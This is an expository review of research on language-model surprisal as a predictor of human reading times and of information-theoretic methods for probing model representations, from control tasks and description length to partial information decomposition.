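Reading times usually come from people reading ordinary text. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) used four typical collections. For Natural Stories, 181 people read ten stories, pressing a key to move through the text, a method called self-paced reading. Dundee, Provo and GECO contain eye movements from people reading newspaper editorials, short passages and a detective novel, respectively.

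The test has four steps:

1. Calculate the surprisal of every word in the text.
2. Fit a regression that predicts each word's reading time from its length and frequency. Many studies add the length and frequency of the one or two words before it, because difficulty with one word often slows the reader on the next.
3. Fit a second regression with surprisal as an extra predictor.
4. Calculate the log-likelihood of both regressions on reading times that played no part in the fitting, and subtract.

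gain = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without surprisal

Suppose surprisal raises the log probability of each reading time by 0.01 on average. The total gain is 100 with 10,000 reading times and 1,000 with 100,000, so total gains are comparable only on the same data.

A positive gain shows that the model's surprisals contain information about reading times beyond what word length and frequency provide. It doesn't show that the surprisals are the right size, because the regression estimates the number of milliseconds per bit from the data. Halving every surprisal would double that estimate and leave the gain unchanged. A positive gain also doesn't show that the model computes its predictions in the same way that readers form their expectations.

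A stricter test fixes in advance how many milliseconds of reading time each bit of surprisal adds. Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen established the method in 2021, and *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) uses it. Researchers fit the regression to ordinary sentences and apply it unchanged to garden-path sentences, such as "After the guests left the room grew quiet". Readers first take "the room" as the object of "left" and have to revise that at "grew". If surprisal accounts for all processing difficulty, the regression should predict how much they slow down. Oh and Linzen say that people often have severe difficulty with such sentences, but current models predict only very mild difficulty. They suggest that the models have enough memory to keep track of several possible structures at once.

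### From tokens to words

The first step of the test, calculating each word's probability, is easy to get wrong. In GPT-2, Pythia and many other models, a token includes the space before a word but not the space after it. The token for "mark" is also the first token of "marker", so its probability covers both words. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, and Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, independently identified this error in the usual calculation. Oh and Schuler proved that this error can make the probabilities of all possible words add up to more than one.

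Their correction uses the probability of a boundary, meaning that the next token starts a new word:

P(w | C) = P(tokens of w | C) × P(boundary | C, w) / P(boundary | C)

In an invented example, the token "mark" has probability 1/64 after "She saw the", and a new word follows it half the time. If a word boundary after "the" is certain, the corrected probability of "mark" is 1/64 × 1/2 = 1/128, so its surprisal is 7 bits instead of 6. The correction subtracts that extra bit from the surprisal of the next word. If "in" has probability 1/8 after "mark" and a boundary after "in" is also certain, its corrected probability is 1/8 ÷ 1/2 = 1/4, and its surprisal falls from 3 bits to 2.

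This matters most where the model assigns a high probability to punctuation, as it may for a comma after "room" in "After the guests left the room grew quiet". The usual calculation lowers the probability of "grew" because the comma is missing, although a reader can already see that there is no comma. On sentences of this kind, the correction lowered Oh and Schuler's estimates of the slowdown on the two words after the critical one. The models therefore underestimate human difficulty by more than earlier studies had suggested. On ordinary text, the correction reduced the gain in Oh and Schuler's tests but increased it slightly in Pimentel and Meister's. Oh and Schuler suspect that different baseline predictors explain the disagreement.

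A tokeniser can also split a word where no reader would. Nair and Resnik (2023), in *Words, Subwords, and Morphemes*, give the example of "tulip bulbs". Their tokeniser splits off "lip", and for a model that uses only a few preceding tokens, "bulbs" is much less predictable after "lip" than after "tulip". *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024) treats such mismatches as an algorithmic problem with no bearing on theory. Researchers can solve it, on this view, by converting token probabilities into probabilities of character strings. *surprisal is Not a Theory* disagrees, arguing that characters, tokens and words are different hypotheses about what readers predict, so a researcher who chooses the unit that best fits the reading data is changing the theory under test.

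### Larger models, worse predictions

Early studies found that language models with better next-word predictions also predicted reading times better, and Adam Goodkind and Klinton Bicknell reported in 2018 that this relationship was linear. From about 2022, studies of larger transformers found the opposite trend. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested five GPT-Neo and eight OPT models on two datasets and found that models with better next-word predictions consistently fitted reading times worse.

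More training has the same effect. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models of current size fit reading times best after about two billion tokens, less than 1% of what the Pythia models see in training. The older and newer findings are compatible, because when Oh and Linzen compared a wide range of models on the same data, the gain rose with prediction accuracy up to a point and then fell.

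Many of these studies used Natural Stories. According to a May 2025 announcement in its official repository, the original release had shifted the self-paced reading times by one word. *surprisal is Not a Theory* asks why surprisal had seemed to predict reading times so well when they were matched to the wrong words. The error cannot explain the effect of model size, because the same effect appears in the eye-tracking data.

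A more worrying possibility was data leakage, since many of the texts are online and larger models might have memorised them. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, searched two training sets, of about 300 billion and 8.7 billion tokens, for passages from five reading corpora. Only some Provo passages appeared in full, most of them fewer than ten times. The researchers then trained three models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on 20.9 billion tokens that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any passage. Larger models still fitted worse on all five corpora. When the researchers trained the models further on the reading texts, the fit worsened most for the larger ones. Leakage would therefore exaggerate the effect of size, but it isn't needed to produce it.

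In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler (2025) looked for the same pattern in brain imaging, where an earlier study with fewer models had found no trend. They used surprisals from 17 models to predict two datasets. The first came from 78 people who listened to the Natural Stories while a scanner measured blood oxygen in their brains every two seconds. The second came from two experiments, with eight and six people, and had one measurement per sentence, which they predicted from the surprisal of the last word.

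Larger models fitted both datasets worse (p < 0.01 and p < 0.05), but the trend in the second dataset was no longer significant when Lin and Schuler averaged the responses across participants. Neither baseline included word frequency, so smaller models may have fitted better partly because their surprisals follow frequency more closely. The result doesn't extend to all brain data, since several studies have found that larger models better predict the N400, an electrical response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

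### Rare words, memory and short sequences

Larger models' surprisals are lower by different proportions for different words. If the proportion were the same for every word, the regression could rescale the surprisals and fit just as well. Oh, Yue and Schuler divided the words of their four corpora into five groups by frequency and compared models from four families. The disadvantage of larger models was greatest in the rarest fifth, where their predictions were much more accurate than those of smaller models and the regressions underestimated reading times. Because larger models' surprisals were lower overall, the regression assigned more milliseconds to each bit and so overestimated reading times for common words.

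The timing also fits this explanation. Pythia models of different sizes had similar surprisals for the first 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. From step 2,000, the larger models predicted rare words better than the smaller ones did, and their fit to reading times worsened faster.

Oh and Linzen attribute the mismatch to memory. Few readers could complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", but a model trained on enough text can. Llama 3, for instance, was trained on as many as 15 trillion words. Models also retain the earlier words of a text much better than readers do. When a passage is repeated, they give its words probabilities close to one, while people's predictions improve far less. In several studies, limiting a model's access to earlier words improved the fit to reading times. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with model size because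 the researchers changed only the model's memory.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times mostly follow simple statistics, such as how often one word comes after another. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, so their eyes may have to move on before the brain has fully combined the earlier words. In the Provo data, counts of single words and pairs generally predicted reading times better than counts of longer sequences did. Michaelov and Levy then compared saved copies of the Pythia models from different points in training. The more closely a copy's surprisals followed word-pair statistics, the more closely they followed the time readers first spent on each word. These two measures of closeness had a correlation of 0.993 on Provo and 0.967 on GECO, and two other families of models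 showed the same pattern.

These high correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because successive copies of one model are far from independent, and Michaelov and Levy correlated surprisal with reading time without first removing the effects of word length and frequency. Their explanation also overlaps with the one based on rare words, because models learn short sequences before they learn to predict rare words from richer context.

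*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates the explanations better, using Chinese text. The researchers trained five models from scratch on the same 30 billion tokens and saved 40 copies of each during training. Chinese is written without spaces, so a token can cross the word boundaries marked in an eye-tracking corpus. The researchers therefore merged neighbouring words and tokens into the shortest spans whose boundaries matched. The table gives the gain for total reading time late in training. Gains can be compared only within a row.

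| Corpus | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN, a detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| HKP, news reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| MECO, encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The effect of size therefore depends on the corpus, even when the training text is the same. Word-sequence statistics do not explain the difference, because in the largest model the correlation with three-word statistics fell by 0.19 from its peak on both GECO-CN and HKP, while the gain fell by 3% on GECO-CN and 24% on HKP. Zhu and colleagues suggest that genre may matter, since GECO-CN is the only narrative. But the English GECO is also a detective novel, and larger models predict its reading times worse. The gain was positive for every saved copy, including those from the first training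 step, so a positive gain alone is weak evidence that a model has learned to predict as people do.

### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

All these studies took surprisal from a model's last layer. The logit lens is a way to calculate it from an earlier one. A model normally turns the last layer's vector into scores by normalising it and multiplying it by an output matrix W. The logit lens applies the same operations to the vector h(ℓ) from layer ℓ, skipping the layers in between:

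P(next token | layer ℓ) = softmax(normalise(h(ℓ)) × W)

Earlier layers may arrange information differently from the last one, so a variant called the tuned lens first applies a linear transformation to the vector. Researchers train a separate transformation for each layer to match the model's final predictions, without using human data.

*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to 21 models and compared the results with 15 sets of human data. On the self-paced reading times for Natural Stories, the average gain was 23.75 thousandths in the second fifth of the layers and 7.11 in the last fifth. The order reversed, with gains of 4.26 and 31.81, when people read the same stories in the Maze task, which has them choose the correct next word from two options. The difference therefore comes from the task, which probably makes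 people use more of the context.

When Kuribayashi and colleagues took the best layer of each model, larger models generally fitted the human data as well as smaller ones or better, except on the Maze data for Natural Stories. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, even though larger models tend to have more layers and so more chances of a good fit. About 80% of the layers in a typical large model beat the best last-layer score in its family, though with the tuned lens the share was below half in several cases. In a test on 13 languages, the best layer was again usually not the last, but larger models still did worse than smaller ones in several.

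The earlier layers' surprisals also resembled word-pair statistics more closely. Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that large models contain smaller, human-like ones. A more modest interpretation is that early layers have used less of the context, and that self-paced reading and first-pass eye movements depend mainly on nearby words. This would also explain why models fit reading data better early in training.

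### Similar predictions from different computations

*surprisal is Not a Theory* draws a different conclusion from intermediate layers, that surprisals from different models are not interchangeable. It compares GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, on about 52,000 completions that people gave to 3,085 sentences. At the last layer, the probabilities from Pythia and GPT-2 correlate at 0.92. The logit lens, however, shows that Pythia's probabilities rise gradually from layer to layer, while GPT-2's change sharply at the end. Pythia's top guesses in early layers are often strings of brackets, whereas most of GPT-2's are real words at every layer.

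The logit lens may account for part of the contrast between GPT-2 and Pythia. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores, so even its early vectors give sensible words. Pythia uses two separate matrices, which the paper gives as the likely reason for the brackets. Pythia's early layers could contain useful predictions that the logit lens cannot read. A comparison using the tuned lens would be fairer.

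Defenders of surprisal theory can also reply, as Richard Futrell, Edward Gibson and Levy argued in 2020, that the theory was meant to be neutral about representation. In the calculation with the surviving possibilities, the answer is 3 bits whether those possibilities are grammatical trees, meanings or vectors. Two networks that compute the same surprisal in different ways are therefore not evidence against the theory.

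This reply defends the formula, but it does not justify taking the probabilities from whichever model is convenient. The theory concerns the reader's probabilities, and a model's are only a substitute for them. Pythia's probabilities correlate with the human completions at only about 0.43, compared with 0.92 between the two models, although sparse human answers account for some of the gap. Neutrality gives no reason to prefer a small model to a large one, or layer 5 to layer 12. If researchers choose the model or layer that best fits the reading data, that fit is not independent support for the theory. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* therefore argues that researchers should explain, on grounds other than fit, why a model is a plausible account of a reader.

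## Measuring how much information a representation carries

Surprisal depends on everything a network computes, so it cannot show where in the network a piece of grammatical information is available. A probe answers a narrower question about the vectors at one layer, such as whether they distinguish nouns from verbs. Building a probe takes four steps:

1. Choose a corpus in which linguists have labelled every word. The Penn Treebank, a common choice for English, has about 950,000 words in its training portion, each with one of 45 part-of-speech tags.
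2. Run the sentences through the network and save the vector h for each word at the chosen layer. The network's weights stay fixed.
3. Train a classifier to predict the tags from the vectors. The simplest kind is a linear probe, P(tag | h) = softmax(Ah + b), where training sets A and b. A more powerful probe is a small neural network with one or two hidden layers.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on new sentences.

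Researchers can probe for syntax trees in a similar way. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on and labels the link, so that in "The lion devoured it", "lion" attaches to "devoured" as its subject. The probe takes the vectors of two words and predicts the link or its label. Such probes are usually small. The one in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (2022) has 127,000 trainable parameters, compared with 183 million for the full parser in the same paper.

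Accuracies for different properties are hard to compare because the tasks can differ in difficulty. In an example from *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a speech model's vectors reveal the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this doesn't show that the speaker matters more to the representation. The paper therefore predicts the vectors from the properties instead of the properties from the vectors.

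### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a network that gives each word a context-independent vector and then passes it through two LSTM layers. A linear probe on the first LSTM layer predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, but it had trained on almost a million labelled words. If the vector for "walk" merely identifies the word, a probe can learn from the labels that "walk" is usually a verb, without the network contributing any information about grammar.

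To measure this, Hewitt and Liang built a control task. They drew a random tag for each distinct word and gave it to every occurrence, so "walk" might be a preposition throughout the corpus. Since these tags follow no linguistic rule, a probe can predict them only by memorising words. The selectivity of a probe is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

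The linear probe scored 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. For syntax trees, the control task attached each word to itself, the first word of the sentence or the last, using a rule chosen at random for that word. The probe with one large hidden layer did slightly better on these meaningless links (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

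Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe there even if that layer didn't encode grammar any better.

A probe's accuracy on a control task depends partly on the representation. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the trained network with a random one, this accuracy dropped substantially. Selectivity subtracts control accuracy as if it measured the probe alone, and so also subtracts some of what the researcher wanted to measure.

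Researchers still use control tasks, often designed to test for one particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict from a model's internal state whether it will answer a question correctly. Success rates vary with the state's position in the text, so a probe could score well just by inferring the position. The control preserves these rates by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position. Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so position alone cannot explain their success.

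### Mutual information and the best probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a tag T and a representation R, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R). They reject the idea that a probe should be too weak to memorise, because memorising how words behave is part of knowing a language.

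The entropy of the tags, H(T), is easy to estimate from their frequencies. The second term requires the true probability p of each tag given the vector, which nobody knows. A probe supplies its own probabilities q instead. Its cross-entropy, written H_q(T | R), is the average surprisal of the correct tags under q, and it splits into two parts:

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + average KL(p ‖ q)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p is never negative, so the cross-entropy is never smaller than the true conditional entropy. Substituting it gives a lower bound:

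I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

In Pimentel and colleagues' English data, the tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. Their best probe on BERT, a transformer that learned to fill in missing words, had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. BERT's vectors therefore carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag, apart from sampling error. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.50 bits would have given a lower bound of only 3.11 bits. A better probe raises this bound toward the true value but never past it, so researchers should use the best probe they can train, whatever its size. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data. By this reasoning, it is a mistake to ask whether the probe has "just learned the task", because no probe can learn to predict tags from vectors that carry no information about them.

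The same definition has an uncomfortable consequence. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that no function f of a sentence S can carry more information about T than the sentence does:

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

A network's vectors are a function of the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about its syntax than the words do. If different sentences always produce different vectors, which is practically certain when the vectors consist of real numbers, an inverse function recovers the sentence from its vectors. The words therefore cannot contain more information about the syntax than the vectors do, so the two amounts are equal.

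A trained network, an untrained one and a scheme that assigns every sentence its own serial number would all score the same under perfect probes. Such probes would measure a fact about English, namely how far a sentence determines the tags of its words. The serial number example comes from *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021).

Pimentel and colleagues' own results show that real probes are imperfect. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's vectors must carry at least as much information as fastText's. On parts of speech, the estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. On dependency labels, it was higher in all eleven, by at most 12% of the labels' entropy. The negative differences can only come from probes that failed to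 extract information present in BERT's vectors. The positive differences are also uncertain, because subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a bound on the difference. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure how easily a probe can extract information, but they leave the definition of "easily" to others.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by the length of a message. Two people both have the vectors x₁ to xₙ, but only the sender has the labels y₁ to yₙ. If they shared a trained probe, the sender could transmit the labels in

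−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits,

which is the probe's total surprisal. The receiver has no trained probe, however, so the message must also cover the cost of obtaining one. A simple rule costs little, while a table of memorised words costs a lot.

One way to include this cost is the online code. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without using the vectors, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both people then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue:

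L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their vectors)

Here pᵢ is the probe after training on the first i blocks. In an invented example with 1,000 labels of four kinds, the first 100 labels take 2 bits each to encode, or 200 bits. If the vectors make the labels easy to learn, the next 300 might take 0.8 bits each and the last 600 might take 0.3, for a total of 620 bits. If the probe has to memorise the labels, those two blocks might take 1.8 and 1.2 bits per label, for a total of 1,460. Both probes could reach the same accuracy after training on all the data, but the first would need fewer examples.

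The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − average over β of Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Two people agree in advance on a distribution α over possible weights, and training produces a narrower distribution β. The divergence of β from α is the number of bits needed to specify the weights, and weights that need little precision take few bits.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe of two hidden layers. On ELMo's first LSTM layer, the online code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the context-free word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits and the real ones 173. The variational code gave similar lengths, and training under it shrank the probe's hidden layers from 1,000 units each to between 33 and 75 for the real tags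 and between 137 and 481 for the random ones.

Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Accuracy was higher for ELMo's first LSTM layer than for the second with one random seed and lower with another, while the code was consistently shorter for the first layer. In all ten probe settings, the code for the word vectors was shorter for the real tags. But all ten probes were networks with one or two hidden layers, so these results are little evidence of stability across very different kinds of probe. The amount of data also matters, because in a larger corpus the bits needed to learn a rule are spread over more labels.

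### Usable information

A second definition limits the predictor instead of charging for it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a family V of allowed predictors, for example all linear probes. The V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can achieve, and usable information is the reduction that X makes possible:

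H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over all f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

In the first formula, f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f assigns to y given x. H_V(Y) is the lowest cross-entropy that a predictor in V can reach without any input. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

Suppose two activations each take the value +1 or −1 at random, and the subject is plural exactly when they have the same sign. Together they carry 1 bit of mutual information about the subject's number. A linear probe can do no better than guess, because neither activation helps on its own and no weighted sum separates the two cases. The usable information for linear probes is therefore 0 bits. If a later layer multiplies the two activations, the product is +1 for every plural subject and −1 for every singular one, so a linear probe can use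 the full bit even though the multiplication added no information.

The data-processing inequality thus fails for usable information, and Xu and colleagues argue that it should. An encrypted message contains the same information as the plain text, but only someone with the time to break the code can use it. Likewise, a network can make syntax more usable than it is in the raw words. The measure also depends on direction, since Y may be easy to predict from X even when X is hard to predict from Y. For predictive families of limited complexity, Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the estimation error that shrink as the sample grows.

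The drawback is that every result depends on V, the chosen family of probes. Using a linear probe becomes part of a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores a property, rather than a weak substitute for using a better probe. The theory provides no way to determine which family is right. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) still finds no consensus on how complex a probe should be, and reports results for both linear probes and small neural networks.

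All these probes still train on the correct labels. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, instead train the language model itself with random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right. In one set of 32 runs, accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, but identifying the best run requires the correct answers, so the average gains are safer evidence. In another experiment with random rewards, an earlier and a later saved copy of one model trained on identical responses and gained 2.9 and 13.7 points on average, respectively. The method measures what further training can bring out of a network rather than what a given layer makes available.

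### What a layer adds to the word itself

Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a vector that only identifies the word already predicts most tags. Researchers often correct for this by probing context-free word vectors as a baseline and subtracting that score from a deeper layer's. Hewitt and colleagues show that this subtraction can mislead. A layer might represent only the cases where context overrides a word's usual tag, such as "love" used as a verb. Because such cases are rare, the layer would score worse than the baseline, even though it contains the information the baseline lacks.

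Conditional probing gives the baseline B to both probes. The first probe receives B alone, with zeros in place of the layer's vector. The second receives B and the layer's vector R side by side. The difference between their cross-entropies estimates the conditional usable information:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

Suppose a probe has a cross-entropy of 0.60 bits when given only the word vectors and 0.25 bits when also given a deeper layer. The layer then provides 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 bits of usable information that the word vectors did not. If a probe given only the deeper layer had a cross-entropy of 0.70 bits, the usual method of subtracting this from the word vectors' cross-entropy would give 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 bits, and the layer would seem to add no usable information.

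Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo and RoBERTa, using linear probes. In RoBERTa, subtracting the baseline's score suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already in the word vectors decayed this way, while information from context lasted much deeper into the network. Conditioning made no difference for names or sentiment.

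The method is also relevant to Hewitt and Liang's puzzle about ELMo's two LSTM layers. The table gives four measures for parts of speech, the last of which comes from a different English corpus.

| Measure | First layer | Second layer | Layer it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 97.2% | 96.6% | First |
| Selectivity of a linear probe | 26.0 points | 31.4 points | Second |
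| Online code length | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits | First |
| Usable information beyond the word vectors | 0.21 bits | 0.20 bits | Neither, to any real extent |

The measures give different results because they treat word identity differently. Word identity can raise accuracy and shorten the code, but selectivity is lower for a layer that makes it easy to read. Conditional probing gives both probes the word identity, and most of the difference between the layers disappears. The last row is the best evidence of which layer has more information from context.

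### Floors and ceilings for probe scores

A baseline of word vectors suits parts of speech, but many recent probes look for properties such as the truth of a statement, where other shortcuts exist. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to read each score between two reference points. The floor is the score that a predictor reaches from simple features of the input, which the researcher names in advance. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the result is the share of it that the probe recovers:

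share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is based on the data-processing inequality, which implies that no representation can predict more than its input does. Garg applied the method to four well-known findings about language models. Most of their ceilings are unknown, so he set those to 1, the highest possible score, which can only lower the share recovered.

- **Places.** Earlier probes predicted the coordinates of named places from Llama-2's activations. Short letter sequences in the names already explain 61% of the variance in coordinates worldwide, but the probes recover 63% to 77% of the rest. For places in New York City the floor is 33%, and the probes explain only 22% in the smaller model and 36% in the larger.
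- **Othello.** A model that learned from lists of Othello moves seemed to represent the board. A linear probe for black, white and empty squares scored 0.74, below the 0.80 that comes from knowing who placed each disc and ignoring all flips. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81.
- **Truth.** On statements that compare two numbers, the wording alone predicts truth with 97% to 99% accuracy. Predictors that learned from this wording fell to 49% on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reached 97%.
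- **Users.** Probes read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chat model with 94% to 98% accuracy. Word sequences in the conversation gave 92% to 98%.

The evidence that models represent truth and the Othello board therefore still holds, but the scores for user attributes are almost no evidence either way about whether the model represents them. The conversations were written to reveal those attributes, which left no headroom for detecting a representation in the model.

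Dividing by the headroom also corrects a weakness of conditional probing, in which a drop in the available information can look like a worse representation. Garg trained a transformer to combine the results of several studies, then tested it on noisier studies. The conditional gain for one quantity fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the model still recovered about 95% of what was available. The method's weak point is the floor, because a better predictor using the same simple features would raise it and could shrink some of the surviving findings.

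### Estimating information from attention scores

Another way to avoid arguments about the probe is not to train one. An attention head scores how strongly each word attends to every other word, and some heads' scores follow grammatical links. *More Room for Language* (2024) describes an established way to turn these scores into a tree. The method multiplies the two scores for each pair of words, one from each direction, and then finds the tree that connects all the words and has the highest total score. The links in this tree have no labels or directions.

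Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Parameter-Free Bayesian Framework for Probing Labeled Dependency Trees*, recover the labels as well. Their published code first collects the attention scores for word pairs in annotated sentences. For each head, it then estimates how the scores A are distributed for each dependency label L, such as subject or object. These distributions give the mutual information I(A; L) between the head's scores and the labels. Bayes' rule turns them into a probability for each label:

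P(L | A) ∝ P(A | L) × P(L)

The program builds the tree from these probabilities. Liu and colleagues tested the method on several open models and report that it compares well with many competing methods, including some that train neural networks, although it uses a much simpler model.

This estimate remains nontrivial despite Pimentel and colleagues' result because a single attention score, unlike a sentence's full set of vectors, does not identify the sentence. Heads can therefore differ in how much they reveal about a label. The distribution of one number is also far easier to estimate than that of a vector with thousands of entries. However, the method depends on annotated sentences, and although it requires no network training, the estimated distributions are themselves a fitted model.

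### Information that the network may not use

All these measures describe the information that a predictor outside the network can extract. The network's later layers are also predictors, but they are trained on text rather than on grammatical labels. Even a probe designed exactly like an attention head shows only what such a head could extract, so testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention.

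Probing results call for caution because they do not always match a model's behaviour. Linear probes can often separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), they succeeded on 13.4% of BLiMP's 67 sets of minimal pairs for the smallest Pythia model and on 94.0% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. But *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), which applied three kinds of syntax probe to 32 models, found that the probes' accuracy did not predict the models' accuracy on BLiMP. On agreement pairs, whether the probe found the crucial link, such as the one between subject and verb, matched whether the model got the pair right only 40% to 60% of the time. The models may use the link in a form that these probes miss, or may not need it for these sentences.

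A probe's accuracy doesn't show which directions in a model's activations to change. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) used two sets of directions in a Llama model's activations to sort its failures on medical questions into three types. The two sets had very different geometry but sorted the failures with nearly the same accuracy, 51.2% and 51.5%, so accuracy gave no reason to intervene on one set rather than the other.

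## Shared and combined information between model components

The measures so far assess one representation at a time, but a model's output usually depends on many attention heads and layers at once. Adding up each component's mutual information with the output can therefore count shared information twice or miss information that components carry only in combination. If two heads both carry the subject's number, each may have 1 bit of mutual information with the verb. The two together still have only 1 bit, but their scores add up to 2. If the verb instead depends on a combination of two heads, each head may score 0 bits even though the pair determines the verb.

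The standard example of the second case is exclusive-or. The target Y is 1 when two random bits, X₁ and X₂, differ, and 0 when they match:

| X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely, so Y has an entropy of 1 bit. Given only one of the two bits, Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(Y; X₁) = I(Y; X₂) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Given both, only one row remains, which determines Y, so I(Y; X₁, X₂) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Similarly, the subject's number in the earlier example could be read only from the two activations together. A researcher who scored components one by one would dismiss both and miss the information they provide in combination.

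### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced partial information decomposition to separate these cases. Redundant information about the target is available from either source, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. Three identities tie these parts to mutual information:

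I(Y; X₁, X₂) = Red + Unq₁ + Unq₂ + Syn

I(Y; X₁) = Red + Unq₁

I(Y; X₂) = Red + Unq₂

In the exclusive-or example, the left sides of the last two equations are 0. No part can be negative, so Red, Unq₁ and Unq₂ are all 0 and the whole bit is synergistic.

Most cases are harder, because there are "three equations and four unknowns", as Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, put it. Someone has to define one of the parts before anyone can calculate the others. Williams and Beer chose redundancy. For each value y of the target, they calculate how much each source lowers the surprisal of y on average, take the smaller amount, and average over all values:

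Red = Σ P(y) × min[ I(Y = y; X₁), I(Y = y; X₂) ]

In one of their examples, Y is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. X₁ reveals only whether Y is 2, and X₂ reveals only whether Y is 1. Whatever the value of Y, the less informative source cuts three options to two, so the redundancy is log₂ 3 − log₂ 2 ≈ 0.585 bits. Each source has 0.918 bits of mutual information with Y, and subtracting the redundancy leaves 0.333 bits of unique information for each. The synergy is also 0.333 bits, and the four parts add up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, the full entropy of Y.

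An older measure, interaction information, equals synergy minus redundancy. Here it is 0.333 − 0.585 = −0.252 bits, which hides the synergy. Conditional mutual information, I(Y; X₁ | X₂), equals Unq₁ + Syn. Conditional probing therefore cannot distinguish information that a layer adds on its own from information available only when the layer is combined with the word vectors.

### Rival definitions of redundancy

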